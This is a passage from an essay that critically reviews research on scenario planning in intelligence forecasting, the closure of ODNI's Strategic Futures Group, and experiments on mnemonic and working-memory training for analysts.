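Dividing each probability by the total would bring the sum back to 100 percent but might not remove the distortion. An expert might start with a 70 percent chance that Canada stays together and a 30 percent chance that it breaks up, then raise these to 78 and 80 percent after the exercise. Dividing by the total of 158 gives 49 and 51 percent, so the expert now thinks a break-up is slightly more likely than not. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes made a similar shift toward the proportions that the scenarios had suggested.

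There is less evidence about accuracy than about inflated totals, and LeCompte calls it limited. Canada did not break up, and an exercise that makes change seem more likely will always look bad when little changes. On a question where something dramatic did happen, the same exercise might have improved the forecasts. Still, Tetlock found that forecasters generally overestimate the chance of change even without scenarios, so on most questions raising their estimates further would probably make the forecasts less accurate.

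### Preparing without predicting

Heuer and Pherson reply that scenarios are meant to prepare policymakers for what might happen, and that judging them as predictions is a mistake. They make a similar claim for What If? analysis, in which analysts imagine that an unexpected event has already happened and explain how it came about. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* quotes them as saying that this makes analysts readier to recognize early signs of a major change and may let a decision maker plan for it.

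Other users of scenarios also say that they offer only possible futures. *Comparing Political Futures* observes that this ostensibly lets scenario planning avoid the argument over whether social science can predict anything. Agencies also separate generating scenarios from forecasting. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 75 structured techniques in which no technique had both as main purposes.

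Preparing for an unlikely future can be worthwhile, just as a fire drill can be when there will probably be no fire. But a government cannot prepare equally for everything. A minister given four scenarios has to decide whether to spend money on evacuating border towns or on monitoring a peace agreement, and that depends partly on how likely each future is. If the exercise has convinced the minister that unplanned war is five times more likely than it is, the government will prepare poorly.

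Researchers can also measure preparation. They could randomly assign analysts to write scenarios, a single forecast, or only a list of indicators. All three groups would then receive a stream of reports in which either a real change slowly develops or nothing important happens. Heuer and Pherson's reply would gain support if the analysts who had written scenarios noticed the change sooner without raising more false alarms. Comparing them with the indicator-only group would show whether the stories themselves add anything. In a second experiment, researchers could ask policymakers to draw up plans and test the plans against several outcomes, including some that no scenario had covered. The researchers should also ask the policymakers for probabilities before and after they read the scenarios, to see whether they treat the scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions.

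One experiment comes fairly close to this. *Overcoming strategic persistence* reports a business simulation in which players had to change a previously successful strategy to succeed. Analyzing multiple scenarios helped them switch, mainly by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though the benefit depended on how well they had done before. This supports the claim that scenarios can weaken a fixed expectation. But the game rewarded change, so it could not show whether the same exercise would lead people to abandon a strategy they should have kept.

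### Confidence, framing and investment decisions

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. Business students forecast quantities that mattered to them, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to counteract another, because people find a detailed story more likely than they should, and this offsets their tendency to be too sure of a single forecast.

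Schoemaker wanted to exploit the same effect that Tetlock treated as a failure. Who is right depends on people's initial confidence, and scenarios might harm only forecasters who are already underconfident, as the Canadian analysts were.

Scenarios do not always lower confidence. In a 1996 experiment by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, psychology students forecast matters such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker's experiment had no control group, and his students knew more about the topics they were forecasting, so either difference might explain the opposite results.

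Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, so the improvement in quality may mean only that the students were happier with their decisions.

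Phadnis and colleagues worked with experienced people making real recommendations. They ran day-long workshops at three US transportation agencies, where company executives, government planners and other specialists assessed investments such as highways, rail lines and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert answered a questionnaire in advance and then read one scenario, chosen partly at random. In the morning, experts who had read the same scenario discussed it and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. In the afternoon, they saw all the scenarios and heard how the other groups had voted. They answered the questionnaire again after each session.

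| What the researchers measured | Before | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| First workshop: judgments with the highest level of confidence | 46% | 46% |
| Second workshop: average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Third workshop: recommendations for the least flexible strategy | 65% | 50% |
| Third workshop: recommendations for the second most flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |

The experts revised 55 percent of their judgments in the first workshop and 69 percent in the second, but their overall confidence stayed the same. Working with a single scenario moved them toward investments that suited it. In the second workshop, 63 percent of changed judgments about investments useful in the expert's scenario became more favorable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. Experts who were completely certain at the start changed only about 36 percent of their judgments, while less certain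 experts in the first workshop changed almost 70 percent.

The shift toward flexible strategies is the best support in these workshops for the claim about preparation, since a flexible plan leaves room to respond to several futures. But no comparison group spent the day discussing the investments without scenarios, so talking with knowledgeable people, or answering the same questions again, could have had a similar effect. The third workshop's 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 experts, and the statistical test treated the pairs as independent, so the result is less certain than the p-value below 0.001 suggests. The researchers did not check whether the flexible strategies turned out better.

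The effect of a single scenario should concern intelligence agencies. An analyst who spends a week writing "planned attack" while a colleague writes "orderly return" may come to interpret every new report in terms of their own story. Having analysts swap stories halfway through would be an easy precaution, but it might cause another problem. Wicke and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Dilek Önkal, Paul Goodwin and Sinan Gönül in which a second scenario pulled people's forecasts too far in the opposite direction from the first.

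### Later tests of forecasting

Tetlock later worked on two studies of scenario training, one by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in 2014 and the other by Welton Chang and colleagues in 2016. In both, people learned to imagine more possible futures before forecasting political events around the world, and the training significantly improved their Brier scores. The Brier score measures accuracy by squaring the gap between a probability and what happened, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

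These results are consistent with the earlier ones. According to Wicke and colleagues, the 2014 training also taught people not to overpredict change and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, the errors Tetlock had found. The 2016 training included the rules of probability and a warning against overcorrecting. Scenarios may be harmless or even helpful to forecasters who know about these errors, but the lessons about probability alone might have produced all of the improvement.

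Wicke and colleagues studied the forecasts people make without being asked. In December 2015, 40 Turkish students brainstormed what might happen within six months if Turkey barred all Syrian refugees. Each student wrote three to six scenarios, the first of which contained 0 to 17 forecasts. On average, 45 percent of the forecasts came true. Students who made more forecasts were no more or less accurate, and those who wrote more scenarios did not write worse ones.

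The 45 percent figure means little because the experiment had no comparison group that forecast without scenarios, and vague forecasts are much easier to get right than precise ones. The experiment does show that scenarios are hard to keep separate from predictions, since most of the students made predictions even though they were told to describe what might happen.

### Global Trends and the Strategic Futures Group

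The best-known public example of alternative futures in intelligence is *Global Trends*, which the National Intelligence Council has published about every four years since the late 1990s. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, described five possible worlds, from a revival of democracies to a world of separate, self-sufficient blocs. The 2017 edition included a story in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced international travel, as a real one did in 2020. For this to support Heuer and Pherson's argument, people who read the story would have to have been better prepared as a result, and the resemblance does not show that they were.

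On August 20, 2025, ODNI (2025) announced a reorganization under Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reported that the office had shrunk from nearly 2,000 employees to about 1,500 since February and would fall to about 1,300. The plan eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote *Global Trends*.

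ODNI says in its fact sheet that the group "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for" and that officials used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and concluded that it violated professional tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda contrary to the President's national security priorities.

Critics gave a different explanation. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* cites former officials who told *The New York Times* that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda. He said the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change without it.

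The fact sheet does not name the standards the draft violated or quote any passage from it, so readers cannot check the charge. A conflict with the President's priorities would not in itself be a violation, because Directive 203 requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. Sullivan's denial is also not evidence about a draft written for publication after he left office. Publishing the draft with the reviewers' comments would let outsiders judge both accounts.

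The closure also makes the group's long-range forecasting harder to resume. The fact sheet says who will take over the work of several other offices but names no successor for the forecasting. Straight Arrow News points out that each edition took months of work under the outgoing administration, so a future government would have to assemble a new team before it could start. That team could read the old reports, but unless earlier analysts had written down why they chose some forces and discarded others, it would have to work that out for itself.

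### Adding probabilities to scenarios

Researchers outside the government have since proposed combining scenarios with numerical forecasts. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper published in May, that this would improve analysts' judgments about the future. They want forecasting to supplement, not replace, the methods agencies already use, with analysts attaching probabilities to carefully worded questions as part of scenario planning, red-team analysis and other existing techniques.

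*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a separate paper by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman from RAND and the forecasting company Metaculus, describes a more detailed procedure. A team writes scenarios, divides each one into its driving forces, and lists observable signals of those forces. The team then turns the signals into questions with definite answers, giving priority to those whose answers would be most informative. A crowd of forecasters estimates the probabilities, and the team uses these estimates to update the scenarios. If the answer to a question turns out to be surprising, the team reconsiders its assumptions.

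In the border case, one question might be whether a brigade commander will publicly contradict the ministry before March 1. Suppose the analysts put the chance at 10 percent if the government has firm control of the army and 60 percent if its control is weak. They can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the answer should change the probability of each quadrant. The starting figures are invented.

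| Quadrant | Before | If a commander contradicts the ministry | If none does by March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks succeed, firm control | 40% | 16% | 48% |
| Talks succeed, weak control | 10% | 24% | 5% |
| Talks fail, firm control | 30% | 12% | 36% |
| Talks fail, weak control | 20% | 48% | 11% |

Each column adds up to 100 percent, so an analyst can raise the probability of a vivid story only by lowering the probability of something else. The probabilities apply to whole quadrants, not to the stories inside them. The quadrant with failed talks and weak control starts at 20 percent, while the story about a patrol and an artillery barrage had a probability of only 3 percent. The last column gives figures for silence, which an analyst relying on memory would probably overlook because nothing happens on March 1 to remind them.

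The table cannot correct a poor choice of forces, and its results depend on figures that the analysts have to guess. But it gives them a dated record of their expectations, unaltered by hindsight, to compare with events. With enough such records, an agency could find out whether its scenarios make its forecasts better or worse.

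## Training the analyst's memory

Lists, matrices and dated forecasts all store information outside the analyst's head. Agencies could also try to improve what analysts recall without looking anything up. *Memory Techniques in the Intelligence Community* (Herr, 2025), an article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, states that US agencies teach analysts to guard against bias but do not train their memories. Cody Herr, an Army intelligence officer, ran an experiment to test the effect of one hour of memory training.

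### Rote learning, assimilation and mnemonics

Heuer describes three ways to commit something to memory. In rote learning, a person repeats the material until they can remember it. In assimilation, the person connects it to a schema already in long-term memory. When no schema fits, the person can use a mnemonic device, an artificial structure for organizing the material. The word HOMES, for example, gives the first letters of the five Great Lakes.

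Heuer thought rote learning was the least efficient of the three. In a 1977 experiment by Arthur Glenberg and colleagues, people repeated a word over and over while trying to remember a number, and were later unexpectedly asked to recall the words. They recalled about 10 percent, whether they had repeated each word for 2, 6 or 18 seconds, according to *Mnemonics I*, a set of Brown University lecture slides.

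People remember material better when they work harder with it. Heuer describes four tasks that people might do with a list of words, from least to most demanding: counting the letters in each word, finding a rhyme for it, picturing it, and making up a story that uses all the words. An analyst who works out how a new report fits with three older ones should remember it better than one who reads it twice.

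Assimilation suits analysts best, but it works only for material related to what they already know. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than general training in reasoning. In a 1983 study, James Voss and colleagues asked people how to solve a problem in Soviet agriculture. Political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few broad solutions. Chemistry professors, like undergraduates, almost immediately listed many specific solutions. Experts on the Soviet Union supported their solutions with longer chains of argument than anyone else.

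A schema can also mislead. Heuer warns of "hardening of the categories", in which people put different things in one category and then remember them as alike. Many Western observers thought of communism as a single movement run from Moscow, so in 1948 they underestimated the split between Stalin and Yugoslavia's leader, Tito.

Heuer thought written aids and trained memory could work together. In his view, a simple model on paper gives the analyst categories for storing new facts, and with use these categories become part of how the analyst thinks. This could partly offset people's tendency to forget what they write down, but only for analysts who keep working with the model.

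### Three methods and an invented report

Herr taught three mnemonic methods, which people can combine. The first, elaborative encoding, turns a dull fact into a vivid picture, preferably a strange or emotional one. It draws on the von Restorff effect, the tendency to remember whatever stands out from its surroundings.

The second, the major system, is for memorizing numbers. Herr credits it to the French scholar Aimé Paris (1798–1866). Each digit stands for one or more consonant sounds, and the user adds vowels to make words.

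| Digit | Sounds | Digit | Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s, z | 5 | l |
| 1 | t, d | 6 | sh, ch, j |
| 2 | n | 7 | k, hard g |
| 3 | m | 8 | f, v |
| 4 | r | 9 | p, b |

The third is the memory palace, or method of loci, in which a person remembers things by imagining them placed along a familiar route. Tradition credits it to the Greek poet Simonides in the fifth century BCE, and ancient orators used it to learn long speeches. American schools still taught a version in the nineteenth century. Emma Willard's *Temple of Time* (1846) had students place historical events and people among the columns of a printed temple.

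Suppose an analyst wants to remember this report: "The 41st Brigade has moved 92 fuel trucks to a depot 37 kilometers from the border."

1. The analyst turns the numbers into words. The digits 4 and 1 give *r* and *t*, which make "rat". In the same way, 92 becomes "pan" and 37 becomes "mug".
2. The analyst pictures a giant rat in a general's cap, frying fuel trucks in a pan and drinking diesel from a mug.
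3. The analyst puts the rat at the front door of a childhood home. The next report, about canceled leave, goes in the hallway as a crowd of soldiers chained to their suitcases.
4. To recall the reports, the analyst imagines walking through the door, sees the rat, the pan and the mug, and turns them back into 41, 92 and 37.

The last step can go wrong. An analyst who remembers the rat as a mouse, the pan as a pot and the mug as a cup will report that the 30th Brigade moved 91 trucks to a depot 79 kilometers away. The analyst may be quite confident of these figures because the picture is so clear.

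### Herr's experiment

The participants were 30 graduate students at the National Intelligence University, the US intelligence agencies' university. All were federal intelligence employees with experience of analysis, and they had finished a ten-week refresher course in analysis about two weeks earlier. Herr randomly assigned half of them to an hour of training in the three methods, with a short video, slides, whiteboards and handouts. The other half received no training.

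Everyone then had five minutes to study a sheet of invented intelligence reporting that listed 15 actors, each paired with an action, in a fixed order. Herr counts this as 45 items, presumably the actors, the actions and their positions. The participants took a five-minute break, when they could chat but not discuss the test or write anything down, and then filled in a blank version of the sheet. They filled it in again a week later in a surprise retest.

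Herr also scored how far people's answers were out of order:

sequence index = (sum of position errors ÷ 2) ÷ number of correct responses.

The sum is halved because one mistake usually displaces two items. If someone swaps the second and third items, each is one place out, so the errors add up to 2 even though the person made only one swap.

The trained group scored 45 percent higher overall than the untrained group and recalled 57 percent more after a week. If the untrained group recalled 20 of the 45 items, for example, the trained group would have recalled about 31. Trained participants were five times as likely to get a perfect score.

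However, they made significantly more near-miss errors, such as writing "jump" or "leap" when the word was "hop". Herr thinks they remembered the picture but chose the wrong word for it. Such a slip does little harm in a list like this, but in a real report the difference between "warned" and "threatened" could matter a great deal.

A later version of the article, in the National Intelligence University's *Proceedings of NIU's Intelligence Studies Summit 2025* (2025), adds a table comparing the two groups. Five of the trained participants and four of the others already knew something about memory techniques, so earlier knowledge cannot explain much of the gap. On average, the trained group was younger (32 versus 35) and had less experience in intelligence (six years versus nine).

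The age difference could matter, because participants aged 34 and over scored 21 percent lower than younger ones. But even if everyone in the trained group had been under 34 and everyone in the untrained group 34 or older, age alone would have given the trained group a lead of only about 27 percent. The age effect may also be partly a training effect, since older people were probably more common in the untrained group. Herr recommends the training especially for analysts over 34, but the results show that older participants remembered less, not that they gained more from the training.

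### Does the memory palace work elsewhere?

Other research makes it plausible that the training improved recall. In *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, Ondřej (2025) combined experiments that compared the memory palace with simple repetition. The memory palace improved immediate recall of items in order by 0.88 standard deviations in adults of all ages.

Among adults aged 18 to 50, the group closest to Herr's participants, the estimate was only 0.42 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes. The plausible range was zero to 0.80. Ondřej rated 89 percent of the experiments on younger adults at high risk of bias, often because researchers had lost track of participants or had not described how they assigned them to groups.

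Herr's result looks much larger than this. The overall difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.00000001. If the test counted each person once, that implies a gap of almost three standard deviations with 15 people in each group. One reason may be that Herr taught three methods and then tested people on the kind of material those methods suit, a list of unrelated items in a fixed order. The trained participants also knew they had received special instruction and may have tried harder. An untrained group that had spent the hour practicing lists in its own way would have made a fairer comparison.

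The memory palace works less well in some situations that analysts face. In an experiment by Angelica Moè and Rossana De Beni, 90 high school students learned passages of text. Among students who heard the passages, those who chose their own places for the images did about two standard deviations better than those who repeated the material, by Ondřej's calculation. Among students who read the passages, those using the memory palace did 1.2 standard deviations worse than those who repeated the material. Reading and picturing a scene apparently interfere with each other. Ondřej left the results for written passages out of the main analysis as unreliable, so the averages provide little evidence about reading, which is how analysts take in most of their information.

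Herr's participants benefited even though they read their material. A list may be easier to picture than continuous text because the reader can stop after each line.

People also have to use the method after learning it. In an experiment by Eric Legge and colleagues with 142 students, teaching the memory palace made no significant difference overall. A benefit appeared only when the researchers limited the analysis to students who had followed the instructions. New images may also interfere with old ones when people reuse the same places, and an analyst who reads forty reports a day would soon run out of new places.

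### From recall to better analysis

Herr concludes that the results strongly suggest a link between memory and analytic performance. But the experiment measured recall in place of performance. Participants were not asked to explain the evidence, estimate a probability or choose between hypotheses. Herr's theory treats performance as the product of education, experience and memory, and using recall to measure performance assumes the link that the experiment needed to test.

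One of Herr's findings counts against using recall as a substitute. Participants' scores did not differ significantly with their experience in intelligence, which ranged from one to twenty years. Under the theory, experience makes people better analysts. If so, the test must have missed much of what they gain from it. Herr suggests that the effects of age canceled out the benefits of experience. This is possible, but a sample of 30 is too small to separate the two.

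Herr presents the experiment as support for Heuer, who did believe that memory separates strong analysts from weak ones. But Heuer was writing about how knowledge is organized. He said the key was the ability to recall patterns that connect facts, not "a simple ability to recall facts." Using a memory palace to learn one of de Groot's random boards would not make a chess master better at choosing the next move.

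Psychologists have found that people who remember past episodes better also tend to be more accurate when a judgment requires comparing a new case with old ones. An analyst who remembers six earlier deployments in detail has more to compare with the present one. But the finding is a correlation between people, and it does not show that teaching someone a mnemonic would improve their judgment.

Vivid images could even make judgment worse. Herr supports the use of imagery by quoting Heuer's remark that vivid, concrete and personal information affects people's thinking more than abstract information does. Heuer meant the remark as a warning, in a chapter on biases in evaluating evidence. An analyst who turns the fuel trucks into a giant rat but leaves the ministry's statement as plain text may later give the trucks too much weight. The analyst will also still remember the rat if the agency withdraws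 the report about the trucks.

### Exercises for working memory

Mnemonic methods change how a person stores particular material without enlarging working memory, and the skill tends not to transfer to other material. William Chase and Anders Ericsson trained a student known as S.F., a keen runner, who learned to remember digits as race times. He stored 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. After more than 200 hours of practice, he could repeat back nearly 80 digits but still only about six letters.

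Working-memory exercises have the more ambitious aim of increasing a general capacity that will help with everything else. People practice a demanding task, usually on a computer. In span tasks, they see a series of items and recall them after a short delay. In updating tasks, they keep revising what they remember. In the n-back task, for example, they watch a stream of letters and say whether each matches the one shown perhaps two letters earlier.

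If working memory exercises increased capacity, they would help analysts more than mnemonics could, because capacity limits how many explanations a person can compare at once. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarizes a meta-analysis of 87 studies in which training improved performance on the practiced tasks, or very similar ones, by about 0.8 standard deviations. The gain was about 0.3 on other tests of working memory and less than 0.1 on wider abilities such as reading comprehension and arithmetic.

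Later estimates are lower still. *Can we enhance working memory?* puts the improvement in working memory at 0.18 standard deviations, and finds that many studies overstated it by testing people on tasks they had practiced.

*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies (3,492 participants) to see whether practice on one kind of task helped with another.

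| Training | Effect on the other kind of working-memory task | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Updating tasks | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Span tasks | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

The other abilities included mathematics, processing speed and intelligence. An effect of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The true effect may be smaller, because the studies had to include a control group, but that group didn't have to spend the same time on another activity. The difference between the two kinds of training fell just short of statistical significance.

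None of these studies tested intelligence analysis, and some of the wider outcomes they measured, such as scores on intelligence tests, may be poor stand-ins for it. Herr hopes that better memory will free mental resources for critical and creative thinking, but the research on exercises gives little reason to expect a large effect. Mnemonics might free some capacity by making particular facts easier to retrieve, but forming and decoding the images also takes effort.

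### Briefings and contradictions

Some parts of an analyst's work depend on memory even with excellent notes. Sinclair observes that analysts mostly work in writing, while policymakers' work is "mostly oral and interactive". A minister who asks how many trucks have moved, and then whether the same happened two autumns ago, will not want to wait while the analyst searches a file.

The memory palace is well suited to briefings. Like an ancient orator, the analyst knows the date in advance and has a limited number of points to make in order. Exact figures should still go on a card, because similar mental images are easily confused.

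Noticing that a new report contradicts an old one is harder to train. A searchable archive can produce the old report, but only if something prompts the analyst to look for it. Suppose the analyst has used a memory palace to store the fact about blood supplies on the third stair of an imagined house. The analyst can recall the fact by thinking of the stair, but a new report that the army's medical units are still in their barracks may not bring it to mind, because incoming reports are unlikely to contain that cue.

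An analyst who learned the same fact as part of how this army prepares for an offensive is more likely to recall it, because news about medical units will be a direct reminder. Heuer valued this kind of memory most, and it takes much longer than an hour to build. When analysts file an important report, they can help build this memory by asking what later news would contradict the report and writing the answer under a heading they will see when that news arrives.
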